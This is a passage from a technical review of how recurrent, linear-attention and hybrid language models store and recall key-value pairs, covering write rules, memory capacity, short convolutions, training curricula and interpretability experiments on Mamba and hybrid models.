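A model may favour certain places in the text whatever they contain. The pairs of prompts with Ruth and Omar control for this, because the length and the position of every colour stay the same. Position can also act through the memory itself, however, because rotary position codes make scores depend on distance. For a current fact at distance $d_c$ from the question and an old one at distance $d_o$, with otherwise identical keys, Guo and colleagues derive a score difference equivalent to

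$$s_c - s_o = \sum_b w_b\,\big[\cos(\theta_b d_c + \psi_b) - \cos(\theta_b d_o + \psi_b)\big],$$

where $w_b$, $\theta_b$ and $\psi_b$ are the amplitude, frequency and phase of each rotary component. The sum can have either sign, so the newer fact doesn't automatically win. A position effect of this kind is part of the memory account. The rival explanation is that the model copies from a favoured place without matching keys at all.

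Simple strategies of that sort can score well above chance. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, calculate that in one of their tasks, a model that could identify only which part of the text to copy from would be right 26 percent of the time, against 1.9 percent for random guessing. As a control, they also rearrange which value belongs to which key and count how often the model still gives the original value. A model that looks up the key should give the new value instead, so the count should fall to the level of guessing.

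A model may also fail because it did not learn during training to use the memory it has. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that recurrent models learn recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so one failed training run is weak evidence about capacity. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that long texts put the state in conditions that did not occur during training. To rule out both explanations, researchers can change the training and keep the architecture fixed. If the errors disappear, the memory was large enough, as Boesch and Wee found for one failure that looked like a lack of capacity.

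Finally, the model may never have written the fact under a key that a question about Ruth could match. A simple check is to end the prompt right after the fact and ask the question there. If a model that uses only softmax attention answers correctly there but fails after more text, it must have written the fact, and the later failure comes from the read. In a model with a fixed-size memory, the same result is ambiguous, because the later text may have erased the fact or only obscured it with crosstalk. Telling these apart requires probing the memory matrix.

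## What small models do when trained to recall

These predictions are easiest to test in small models trained from scratch on recall tasks, because the researcher knows every pair in the prompt and can change one part of the model at a time. The results mostly support the account's predictions about write rules and memory size. They also show that a model can fail to recall long before its memory is full, because it did not learn during training what to store.

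### Blocking in animals and in attention layers

In the original blocking experiments, an animal that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light that later accompanied the noise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by proposing that animals learn in proportion to the error in their prediction:

$$\Delta V = \beta\, x^\top (\lambda - xV).$$

Here $x$ lists the cues present, $\lambda$ is the outcome, $V$ holds the association strengths, and $\beta$ is a learning rate. Qiao points out that this is the delta rule, with the cue as the key, the outcome as the value and $V$ as the memory matrix. The additive rule matches an older theory, in which a cue and an outcome become associated just by occurring together.

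To derive the formula for the size of the effect, let cues A and B have perpendicular keys $a$ and $b$ of length 1. Each pairing of A with the outcome $u$ removes a fraction $\beta$ of the remaining error, so after $p$ pairings the error is $\varepsilon u$, with $\varepsilon = (1-\beta)^p$. Then A and B appear together, with the key $a + b$. The memory already returns $(1-\varepsilon)u$ for this key, so the error starts at $\varepsilon u$. Each write adds equally to the responses to A and B, so the response to B approaches $\varepsilon/2$ as the error approaches zero.

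If the first phase used an unrelated cue instead of A, the error starts at $u$, and the response to B approaches $1/2$. The two responses differ by the factor $\varepsilon$ at every step, so

$$1 - \frac{R_{\text{blocked}}}{R_{\text{control}}} = 1 - (1-\beta)^p.$$

In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.3$ and $p = 8$, the response to B is about 0.03 instead of 0.5, a 94 percent reduction.

The derivation assumes that the combined cue's key is the exact sum of the two keys. When Qiao used random cues and rescaled the combined key to length 1, simulated blocking fell from 94 to 67 percent.

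Qiao trained small models with four heads and no feed-forward blocks to recall random pairs, and gave them the blocking sequence only afterward. The one-layer models with the delta rule and the additive rule were about equally good at ordinary recall of eight pairs (0.82 and 0.85), so general skill can't explain a difference in blocking. Qiao measured blocking in two ways:

| One-layer models | Direction test | Combined-cue test |
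|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| Additive rule | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Additive rule with decay | −0.001 | 0.040 |
| Softmax attention | not reported | 0.014 |

The direction test measures how closely the output for B points toward the outcome. It ignores the output's length, so a weak association can score as high as a strong one, and the scores aren't comparable with the 94 percent from the formula. In the combined-cue test, Qiao presented B with a second cue that the model had learned to associate with a different outcome. If B is blocked, the response should be close to the second cue's outcome. Otherwise it should be a mixture of the two outcomes.

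The delta rule scored well above the additive rules on both tests, but the size of the gap differed. Two-layer models gave similar results on the combined-cue test, with 0.109 for the delta rule and 0.021 for the additive rule. The cues in these tests shared no features. With random cues that share features, the direction test detected no blocking in two-layer models under any write rule. So the write rule affects trained models in the predicted direction, but the formula predicts the size of the effect poorly.

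### Extinction without recovery

Psychologists call it extinction when an animal gradually stops responding to a cue that no longer precedes the outcome. The equivalent in an attention layer is writing an empty value under the cue's key. This weakens the association under the delta rule but not under the additive rule. In Qiao's trained one-layer models, empty writes removed 96 percent of the response under the delta rule, 1 percent under the additive rule with decay, and none under the plain additive rule.

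Softmax attention has no counterpart among these learning theories, and its behaviour in this test was hard to predict. When a simulated softmax layer held equal numbers of full and empty values under the same key, its response halved, as expected from an average. In trained softmax models, the response fell by 99 percent, probably because they gave most of their attention to the later, empty entries, perhaps by using their position.

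In animals, an extinguished response often returns after a delay, which suggests that extinction adds a competing memory and leaves the old one in place. A single memory matrix shouldn't show this spontaneous recovery. If later keys are at right angles to the extinguished key, writes under them can't change what the matrix returns for that key, and decay can only shrink that output.

The proof doesn't cover overlapping keys or several layers, so Qiao also tested 60 trained models. At first, two-layer delta-rule models seemed to regain 8 percent of the original response. But these models also leaned toward the outcome after cues they had never seen, and some tests used positions in the text beyond those in training. With controls for both problems, the average rise was at most 0.3 percent in any setting. (For the additive rule this result means little, since its response never went away.)

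The delta rule's ability to erase also helps when facts change. In another of Qiao's tasks, the prompt pairs a set of keys with values, then pairs the same keys with new values, and the model must recall the new values. The cosine similarity between the output and the correct value averaged 0.96 for delta-rule models, 0.85 for additive models, and 1.00 for softmax models.

Learning theory was less useful for creating new designs. Qiao built a write rule, based on a 1980 theory by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, that learns faster about cues whose outcomes have been unpredictable. On a task designed to favor this, trained models barely used the extra mechanism and recalled no better than models with the plain delta rule.

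### Capacity and the number of heads

Qiao measured capacity by simulating a single additive memory with keys of 16 to 256 dimensions and finding the largest number of pairs at which 95 percent of reads passed a test. When the read had to reconstruct the value, capacity grew as $d_k^{1.22}$, so doubling the key dimension multiplied capacity by about 2.3. When the read only had to identify the value, capacity grew as $d_k^{1.89}$, and doubling the key dimension multiplied it by about 3.7. The theory gives exponents of 1 for the first test and slightly less than 2 for the second.

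The reconstruction exponent is too high because small memories fall further short of the theoretical limit than large ones. The limit in this test is a third of $d_k$. With 16 dimensions, the memory held 2 pairs out of a possible 5 or so, and with 256, it held 63 out of about 85. The exponent also depends on the write rule. For identification, it was only 1.48 with the delta rule and 0.79 with decay, so nearly quadratic growth isn't a general property of fixed-size memories.

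A layer with $H$ heads of width $d$ stores $Hd^2$ numbers, so one head of width 64 has as much memory as four heads of width 32. To find out whether the division into heads matters, Qiao trained one-layer models with 1 to 8 heads and widths from 8 to 64, and tested them on 24 pairs. Total memory size explained 98 percent of the variation in error (on logarithmic scales), and the number of heads alone explained about 20 percent. Qiao could build six memory sizes with different numbers of heads, and the version with more heads did better in three of them.

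Increasing the number of heads from one to eight cut the additive model's error from 0.40 to 0.25, but fully redundant heads would have cut it to 0.0007. The 98 percent figure doesn't show that memory size itself is the cause, because models with larger memories also had more trained weights.

The grid also helps explain why Zhong and colleagues got better predictions from linear attention after merging all the heads in a layer. Merging $H$ heads into one multiplies the total memory by $H$.

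### What a short convolution adds

Memory size can't explain why models with equally large memories differ so much in recall. Boesch and Wee trained one-layer models whose memory always held 1,024 numbers, and switched single components on and off. One of these was a short convolution, which mixes each token's keys, values and queries with those of the three tokens before it. It adds a few hundred trained weights but no memory. With 32 pairs, average accuracy was as follows:

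| Component | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | Gated delta rule | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Short convolution | Mamba-2 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Delta-rule erasing, no convolution | RWKV-7 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Delta-rule erasing, with convolution | RWKV-7 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Decay, no convolution | Delta rule | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The convolution added about 0.45 in both models. Erasing old values added 0.32 without a convolution but only 0.03 with one. The small difference for decay is well within the variation between training runs, although decay had appeared to cause a loss of 0.32 in the first three runs.

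The memory account explains why the convolution matters so much. In a one-layer model, the convolution has to act as a previous-token head, bringing information about the preceding token to the value's position. Without that information, the model stores the value under the wrong key and can't look it up later, however large the memory is.

Capacity still matters in these experiments. A 32-by-32 matrix should hold roughly 36 random pairs by the formula for the additive rule, so a prompt with 32 pairs is close to the limit. When Boesch and Wee made the models four times as wide, all of them solved every version of the task.

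Comparisons of whole architectures can also be misleading. Mamba includes a convolution, so comparing it with models that lack one mostly measures the effect of the convolution. In one set of runs, a Mamba-2 model with its convolution scored 0.85, while an RWKV-7 model with delta-rule erasing but no convolution scored 0.70.

### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee found a different failure when most of the prompt was irrelevant. Each prompt listed 4 pairs, continued with distractors, and asked for one value at the end. A two-layer gated delta-rule model with a convolution, the design that had recalled 32 pairs with 98 percent accuracy, got only 1.8 percent right on prompts of 64 tokens, no better than guessing. Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 did equally badly, while a softmax model got every answer right.

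A full memory can't explain the failure on the distractor task. Sixty-four tokens make at most 32 pairs, so even a model that stored every distractor would hold no more pairs than the one-layer version had handled. Accuracy also falls gradually when a memory is overloaded. Without its convolution, the gated delta-rule model fell from 1.00 with 8 pairs to 0.97 with 16 and 0.52 with 32, whereas accuracy on the distractor task was at chance even for the shortest prompts. Decay is also an unlikely cause, because it should do little damage over a few dozen tokens.

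Boesch and Wee then changed the training but not the architecture. Originally, the question always came after all the distractors. In the new curriculum, the distance between the pairs and the question varied at random from zero to the full length. In the first run, which also asked about several pairs per prompt, accuracy at full length rose from 0.021 to 1.000.

This doesn't work every time. With the varied distances alone, 7 of 10 runs from different random starting points got above 0.8, compared with only 1 of 10 with the extra questions alone. The varied distances therefore accounted for most of the improvement. But even one success proves that the memory was large enough.

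Boesch and Wee explain this by noting that the model has to learn to store the pairs and ignore the distractors, and they think a single answer at the end of a long prompt gives it very little to learn from. If the question sometimes comes right after the pairs, the model can learn the easy case and extend it to the harder one. They infer this from the training results, not from the models' activations.

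Longer prompts needed a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, using random distances failed in all nine runs, while gradually increasing the distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs. Increasing it only while the model answered more than 60 percent of the questions correctly worked in all six.

Capacity theory therefore has to count everything the model writes, including what the task doesn't require it to remember. A model that stores everything in a 512-token prompt may hold up to 256 pairs when the task requires only 4. What the model writes depends on its training, so anyone testing capacity has to make sure the model has learned to be selective.

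Training can also teach models to keep old facts when new ones conflict with them. In a harder version of the task, the distractors reuse the original keys with new values, and the right answer is the first value. An ordinary delta-rule write would replace that value. Yet when the distances increased gradually during training, 9 of 10 two-layer models that read only from left to right learned the task. Boesch and Wee hypothesize that the first layer records which keys the prompt has already used, so that the second layer can avoid overwriting their values. In their tests, one-layer models stayed at chance.

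A companion paper reports that the adaptive curriculum also works in language models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, though not in every run of the 8-billion-parameter model. These models recalled only the kinds of tokens they had been trained to recall, and were at chance on others.

### Learning rates as a rival explanation

Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that poor training explains much of the gap in recall between recurrent models and transformers. They base this on more than 3,000 training runs with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect in a narrow range that the tests in *Zoology* could miss. Two-layer softmax models worked over a wide range of learning rates.

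With the right learning rate, a one-layer Mamba reached 99 percent, and 98 percent without its convolution. This seems to contradict Boesch and Wee's main result. A one-layer softmax model, on the other hand, scored 2 percent without a convolution and 99 percent with one. A convolution on the keys alone was enough, and one on the queries alone didn't help. That fits the memory account, because only the first changes the address under which the layer stores a value. (A convolution on the values alone also worked, which is harder to explain this way.)

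Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, got the opposite result for Mamba. Without its convolution, Mamba failed to learn associative recall across a thousandfold range of learning rates. Accuracy jumped when they widened the convolution from one token to two, so that it included the preceding token. But Mamba learned without a convolution on a task where keys and values weren't always next to each other.

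Okpekpe and Orvieto went through the training data 50 times and asked several questions per prompt, while the other study went through it 16 times and asked one. Either difference might explain why the two studies disagree. In Qiao's experiments, longer training did change a result. A task that required two lookups in a row seemed impossible at any depth after 12,000 training steps, but three-layer models solved it when given 20,000.

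Boesch and Wee tested the objection by training their own models at three learning rates. At the best rate, the gated delta-rule model scored 0.87 without a convolution, up from 0.52, and 0.999 with one, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.47 to 0.13. The Mamba-2 model never scored above 0.17 without a convolution, which left a gap of more than 0.4. RWKV-7 with a convolution scored at least 0.997 at the best learning rate, with or without delta-rule erasing.

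Okpekpe and Orvieto are right that poor tuning can exaggerate differences between models, but in these runs the convolution still helped after tuning. The result is less certain for Mamba-2 than for the delta rule, because Boesch and Wee used a simplified version of Mamba-2 that learned less well than the official one.

Not every study has found recurrent models so sensitive to the learning rate. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that pure state space models learned associative recall over a wide range of learning rates, while some hybrid models made up mostly of state space layers did best only in a narrow range.

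The size of each layer's memory also affected Okpekpe and Orvieto's results. On a string-copying task, a Mamba model with 24 layers of width 1,024 got 16 percent right. One with 12 layers of width 1,408 and the same number of parameters got 100 percent. The memory in each Mamba layer is proportional to the layer's width, so the second model had less memory in total but more in each layer.

Convolutions show a similar pattern in larger models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that removing Mamba-2's convolution lowered its performance to that of gated linear attention, which uses an additive write with decay. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of the series, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. The delta rule outperformed the gated additive rule at every size, but its lead nearly disappeared once both models had extra short convolutions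 throughout.

Even then, the models with fixed-size memories were worse than transformers at finding a birth year in 500 tokens of text. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments on synthetic reasoning tasks, the models did worse because small errors in compressing and retrieving information added up, even though each layer had far more memory than the tasks required. Those results suggest that a lack of memory doesn't explain the birth-year result either.

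## Inside models with a fixed-size memory

If the memory account is right, a trained model's state should contain a table of the pairs in the prompt, stored as a sum of keys times values, and a researcher with the layer's weights should be able to read it. Researchers have found such a table in small Mamba models, where the theory predicts it. In large hybrid models, the facts appear to be mostly in the key-value cache, and the fixed-size memory serves a different purpose.

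### The recall circuit in Mamba

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of Mamba matter for recall by training one-layer models on 16 key-value pairs, leaving out one more component each time. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent without the decay, the gate and the nonlinear activation, and with a convolution of two tokens instead of four. Without any convolution, it fell to 6 percent. Picking one of the 16 stored values at random would give the same score, so the state probably still held the values but not which key each one belonged to.

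This leaves a two-token convolution followed by linear attention. Let $x_t$ be a row vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the entry for token $t$ and 0 everywhere else.

1. The embedding matrix $E$ turns each token into a vector $x_t E$ of $D$ numbers.
2. The convolution puts the previous token's vector next to the current one, so the layer has both "Ruth" and "red" when it reaches "red".
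3. A second matrix $F$ compresses the previous token's vector into a key of $N$ numbers. The current token's vector serves as the value, and the layer adds their product to the state: $S_t = S_{t-1} + (x_{t-1}EF)^\top (x_t E)$.
4. When "Ruth" appears again, the layer computes the query $x_t EF$ from it and multiplies the query by the state. It then compares the result with every token's embedding and outputs the closest.

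If $D$ and $N$ were as large as the vocabulary, the model could skip the compression. The state would then be a table $T$ with a row and a column for every token, and a 1 in the row for "Ruth" and the column for "red". With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, this table has about a million entries. The real state is a compressed copy with only $N$ times $D$ entries:

$$S = (EF)^\top\, T\, E.$$

The compression works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of dimensions needed to keep all the dot products within a fixed error grows only logarithmically with the number of vectors. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores each item under a short code computed from its key.

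### Reading the table out of the state

The raw state looks random because each pair is spread over all the state's entries. Looking at the weights doesn't help much either. Suppose a trained model multiplies an embedding matrix $E$ by a matrix $P$. For any rotation $Q$, replacing these matrices with $EQ$ and $Q^\top P$ leaves the outputs unchanged, because $EQQ^\top P = EP$. Two models can therefore compute the same thing with weights that look unrelated, and neither model's weights have to match those in the theory.

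Products of weights that begin and end at the vocabulary don't have this problem, because any rotation in between cancels. Koren and colleagues use two such products. The first gives how strongly a question matches a stored entry. The question and the entry each consist of a current token and the token before it, so this product has four blocks, one for each combination. The theory predicts that only the block comparing the question's current token with the entry's previous token is nonzero. The second product gives a stored entry's effect on the output scores, which should depend only on the entry's current token. Trained linear models matched both patterns almost exactly.

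Training could have found a different solution, so this is evidence about the mechanism. For example, Huang and colleagues had proposed a circuit in which each key has its own place in the state, so that undoing the compression of the values would be enough to reveal the table. In the trained models, revealing the table also required undoing the compression of the keys.

To recover the table, they multiply the state by the weights that produce queries on one side and by the weights that produce outputs on the other. In the simple circuit this gives

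$$(EF)\, S\, E^\top = (EF)(EF)^\top\, T\, E E^\top \approx T,$$

because $(EF)(EF)^\top$ and $EE^\top$ contain the dot products between token vectors, which are close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. For trained models, the full products of weights take the place of $EF$ and $E$. The result closely resembled the true table of pairs, for several sizes of state.

The recovered table is weak evidence for the model's circuit. In a linear model, the table's entry for "Ruth" and "red" is the score that the model would give "red" if the question were about Ruth, so any linear model that answers correctly will have the right value as the largest entry in each stored key's row, whatever circuit it uses. The weight products are better evidence. The table is still useful because it shows the model's answers to every possible question at once. It also shows what the state would return for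 keys that were never in the prompt, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

The trained models also improved on the simple circuit. The convolution pairs every token with the one before it, so "Ruth red Omar green" produces the useless entry "red, Omar" as well as "Ruth, red". With random vectors, these extra entries would double the crosstalk. Training put the key vectors at right angles to the value vectors, so a question about a key picks up almost nothing from the useless entries. This was possible because the task uses separate tokens for keys and values, whereas in ordinary text the same word can be a key in one sentence and a value in the next.

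In another test, each key appeared several times with different values, and the model had to give the latest one. One-layer models did no better than choosing at random among that key's values, as we would expect from an additive write. Adding a second layer fixed this, even when the total state size stayed the same. Koren and colleagues explain that the first layer can read the old value and the second can write the difference between old and new. If so, the two additive layers together implement a delta rule.

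### A law for recall

The circuit also gives a formula for the probability of a correct answer. As in the earlier calculation for identifying a value, the right value scores about 1 and a wrong one about 0, both with some noise. With $N_f$ facts in the prompt, crosstalk from the other facts adds a variance of $N_f/(ND)$, and the overlap between the right value and a wrong candidate adds $1/D$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N_f}{ND} + \frac{1}{D} = \frac{N_f + N}{ND}.$$

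With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the highest wrong score is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln V}$. The right value wins if its own score, 1 plus noise of size $\sigma$, is higher than that. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$, the probability of recall is

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right).$$

Suppose $V = 1{,}024$, $N_f = 16$ and $N = 16$, and we want 99 percent recall. The second square root is 3.72. Since $\Phi(2.33) = 0.99$, the first has to be 2.33 larger, or 6.05, so $ND/(N_f+N)$ has to be 36.6. That fraction equals $D/2$ here, so $D$ has to be about 73.

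Doubling $N$ to 32 would lower the required $D$ to 55, and doubling the number of facts would raise it to 110. Vocabulary size matters much less. Increasing it almost fiftyfold, to 50,000 tokens, would raise the required $D$ only to 97.

A state with $N = 16$ and $D = 73$ contains 1,168 numbers. The 16 facts amount to 144 bits, because each has one of 512 possible values, which takes 9 bits to specify. So the model uses about eight numbers to store one bit. Koren and colleagues prove that the size of any fixed-size memory must grow at least in proportion to $N_f \log V$. The state here already grows at that rate, so a better design could improve only the constant factor, though by this count there is plenty of room to do so.

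The formula leaves out one source of noise. If another name's key overlaps with Ruth's, that person's colour gets a higher score, with an extra variance of $1/N$. In the example, this extra variance is 0.063, more than twice the 0.027 that the formula includes. The noise affects only the 15 other stored values, but with random keys it could add roughly one error per hundred questions. The estimate of 73 is therefore probably a little low for a state with so few key dimensions.

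The researchers tested the law by training models with many combinations of $N$ and $D$. The linear models' accuracies were close to the predicted curve. For prompts with several questions, $N_f$ has to be multiplied by about 5/4, because the tokens between the questions add some accidental pairs. Extra layers had the same effect as a larger $N$. One layer with $N = 12$ and four layers with $N = 3$ both recalled about 38 percent.

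The fit has several limits:

- The derivation covers only the linear model. The full Mamba followed the same curve after the researchers halved the multiplier of $N_f$, but they chose that value to fit the results.
- They report the best of three to five training runs for each size. That is reasonable for measuring capacity, but it hides the training failures that Boesch and Wee found so important.
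- In larger tests, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and up to 1,000 pairs, accuracy fell faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew. The slope was 1.18 to 1.56 times the theoretical one.

The evidence from language models is only qualitative. Pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters recalled less from lists of random letter strings and numbers as the lists got longer. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones didn't rank in order of size.

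### Similar accuracy, different mechanisms

A good fit to an accuracy curve doesn't show that other models use the same circuit. Arora and colleagues, whose work on Mamba's convolution came up earlier, compared the mechanisms of several architectures by patching. They trained small models on prompts with 32 pairs. They then corrupted the relevant key in the prompt, which ruined the answer, and restored a single vector from the uncorrupted run between the first and second layers. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models:

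| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100 | 5 | 100 | 4 |
| Based | 99 | 7 | 99 | 7 |
| Mamba | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| DeltaNet | 85 | 1 | 1 | 85 |

The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention. In Based and in the softmax model, the first layer only attaches the key to the value's position, and the second layer does the lookup. This is the two-step pattern of an induction head. In Mamba and in DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, the first layer does the lookup and moves the answer to the question's position.

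Based therefore shares its two-step mechanism with softmax attention, although its lookup uses a fixed-size memory like Mamba's. We can't tell where to look for the stored pair just from the kind of memory a model has. A researcher who patched only the value's position between Mamba's layers would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the model never connects keys with values.

The connection is inside the first layer. Arora and colleagues patched the output of Mamba's convolution and found that, in nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the convolution moved information about the key to the position of the next key, one token after the value, rather than to the value itself.

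This seems to conflict with the circuit of Koren and colleagues, in which the write happens at the value. The length of the convolution probably explains the difference. With a two-token convolution, the layer has both the key and the value only at the value's position. Mamba's usual convolution spans four tokens, so at the next key the layer can still reach the previous key and its value, and can write the pair there. In both cases, the key and the value enter the state together, as the memory account requires.

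The same architecture can store its pairs in different places, depending on the task and on which components it has. Even without a convolution, Mamba had learned the task where keys and values weren't always adjacent. On that task, Arora and colleagues found that restoring the value's position repaired most of the damage in the models without a convolution. Those models had switched to the two-layer mechanism of the softmax models.

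### Gather and aggregate heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for retrieval circuits in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They began with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model has to answer with the letter of the right option, so even a model that has learned the answer still has to find its letter in the prompt.

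They found that two kinds of heads do this together. A gather head collects the contents of each option at the option's last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these summaries and gives the most weight to the right one. In the memory account, the gather head prepares what the model stores for each option, and the aggregate head reads it.

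A single head can have a large effect. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B, a softmax model, down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two. The reduced model still scored 66 percent on MMLU. Removing either head lowered this to about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, while scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed.

The pruning had removed any backup, but the same heads also mattered in the intact model. On lists of 20 key-value pairs, the intact model recalled 86 percent. Removing the gather head lowered this to 76 percent, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62 percent. These heads are an exception to the prediction that removing one head has little effect on average.

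Falcon-Mamba-7B and the Mamba-2-based Llamba-8B had the same kinds of heads, although neither model uses softmax attention. Their reads are also weighted sums of earlier values, so we can compute how much weight each token gets, just as for attention. To test the mechanism, the researchers removed all other heads from the last two layers of each pruned model. They then blocked every connection except those within an option and those from the end of the prompt to the summaries. All three models scored as well on MMLU as before.

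Falcon-Mamba is a more convincing case than Llamba, which was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer. Llamba's gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, so their arrangement may come from Llama.

The difference is in how sharply the heads focus. Mamba's aggregate heads also gave weight to the tokens around each summary, and the Mamba models needed more of them. The pruned Llama kept 98 percent of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95 percent and Falcon-Mamba four to keep 86 percent. Removing 20 of the relevant heads from the full models cut Llama's score from 68 to 38 percent, but Llamba's only from 61 to 59.

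The memory account would predict reads of this kind, because a head without an exponential can't easily suppress stored items that partly match the query. Spreading a read over several heads helps if their crosstalk differs and partly averages out.

A swap experiment supports the idea that aggregation is the weak point. In a version of Llamba whose layers had each learned separately, MMLU accuracy was 33 percent, although scores on general knowledge were close to Llama's. Replacing layer 17 with the original softmax layer raised MMLU accuracy to 50 percent, and replacing just one head in that layer raised it to 44 percent. Replacing most other layers made no difference or lowered the score.

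These findings seem to contradict those of Arora and colleagues, who found different mechanisms in softmax and Mamba models. Bick and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the other study's use of artificial tasks and models of at most three layers. Their explanation is plausible, particularly since Mamba changed mechanism when the task and its components changed. For the same reason, the table recovered from a one-layer Mamba is weak evidence about where a large Mamba model stores its facts.

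### Removing softmax attention from hybrid models

A hybrid model has both kinds of memory, so researchers can test which one it uses. Bick and colleagues tested Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for every softmax layer. They stopped nine softmax heads from reading at the last position and left the Mamba-2 layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64 to 35 percent, while accuracy on general knowledge stayed at about 70 percent. The model apparently relies on softmax attention, rather than its Mamba-2 layers, for aggregation.

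Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, went further and turned off every softmax head. They tested two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, on finding one relevant sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated text. Retrieval fell to 0 percent in all three models. In the main version of the test, the heads were off only while the model wrote its answer, so the model had read the prompt normally and its state contained whatever it usually contains. Giving the model the text and question twice, a technique meant to help recurrent models, didn't restore retrieval.

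General damage can't easily explain this. Silencing all the softmax heads lowered Jamba's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by only about 7 points. Its MMLU score fell by about 42 points, but by only 6 when the researchers kept the five most focused of the 32 heads in each softmax layer. With those heads, Jamba also found the hidden sentence nearly every time.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Their experiment shows that retrieval needs softmax attention, but it doesn't show that attention is enough on its own. As they acknowledge, silencing a layer also changes the input to every later layer. The recurrent state could also hold a fact that the model hasn't learned to read from it, and a probe might find that fact.

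Another experiment suggests that the rest of the model does contribute. When RecurrentGemma-2B read the prompt with softmax attention silenced and then answered with it restored, its score rose from 50 to 69 percent. The keys and values in the cache must therefore have come from the rest of the model, including its recurrent layers.

The same model passed a version of the reweighting test for softmax attention. Restricting its attention heads to the relevant sentence while it answered raised the score from 50 to 86 percent, and hiding only that sentence lowered it to 4 percent. So the cache often contained the answer even when the model failed to give it. Spreading attention evenly over the sentence's tokens also gave a score of only 4 percent, which suggests the exact weights within the sentence also matter.

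### Linear attention that builds the query

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied what the linear-attention layers in hybrid models do for retrieval. They tested Qwen3.5, which combines softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which combines it with Mamba-2. Each prompt listed eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value for one key.

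They first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer, and then jumped to two thirds of its full level. This layer reads the list. The linear layers were also necessary. Removing only the first linear layer cut accuracy to 5 percent or less in every model they tested this way, even with all the softmax layers intact.

The early linear layers had a modest role. The researchers replaced the first block, a group of three linear layers, with a fixed matrix that processes each token separately and can't carry information between tokens. Retrieval remained perfect, although the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. For this task, the block doesn't need to store any pairs and only has to preserve each token's identity in a form that later layers can use.

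Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the last-token output of the block just before layer 19 from the first prompt into the second, and the model answered the first prompt's question in 99 percent of cases. Copying any other block's output had no effect.

This block mainly determines the query. When the researchers left it out of the query computation alone, layer 19 gave the most attention to the right entry in about half the prompts. When they left it out of the key computation alone, the right entry always got the most attention.

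They also copied the block's recurrent state just before the last token and let the model process that token itself. This redirected the answer in 99 percent of cases too. Replacing only the block's input at the last token never redirected the answer. The state therefore carried the name of the key in question from earlier tokens to the end of the prompt.

Removing the block gave a very different picture from copying its output:

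| Model | Accuracy without the block | Answers redirected by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Granite 4.0, 1B | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite 4.0, 7B (two blocks) | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Removing the block in Qwen3.5-9B cut layer 19's attention to the right entry from 83 to 6 percent, but later softmax layers compensated, so the block would look irrelevant if judged only by accuracy after removal. In Qwen3.5-27B, several blocks contribute to this function. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100 percent, but copying them together redirected 98 percent of the answers.

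The block's computation also works in a different model family. Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-building blocks of the 7-billion-parameter Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted matrices to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94 percent, compared with 0 percent when the blocks were removed and 14 percent when a fixed matrix replaced them. The reverse transplant worked much less well, raising accuracy only from 35 to 46 percent. The original block reached 75 percent under the same conditions.

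### Which memory holds the facts

A model whose only memory is a fixed-size state has to hold the facts in that state, and the experiments on small Mamba models show how it can do so. In hybrid models, the evidence suggests that the model looks up facts in the key-value cache. The state still works as a memory in these models, but experiments have shown only that it carries the question.

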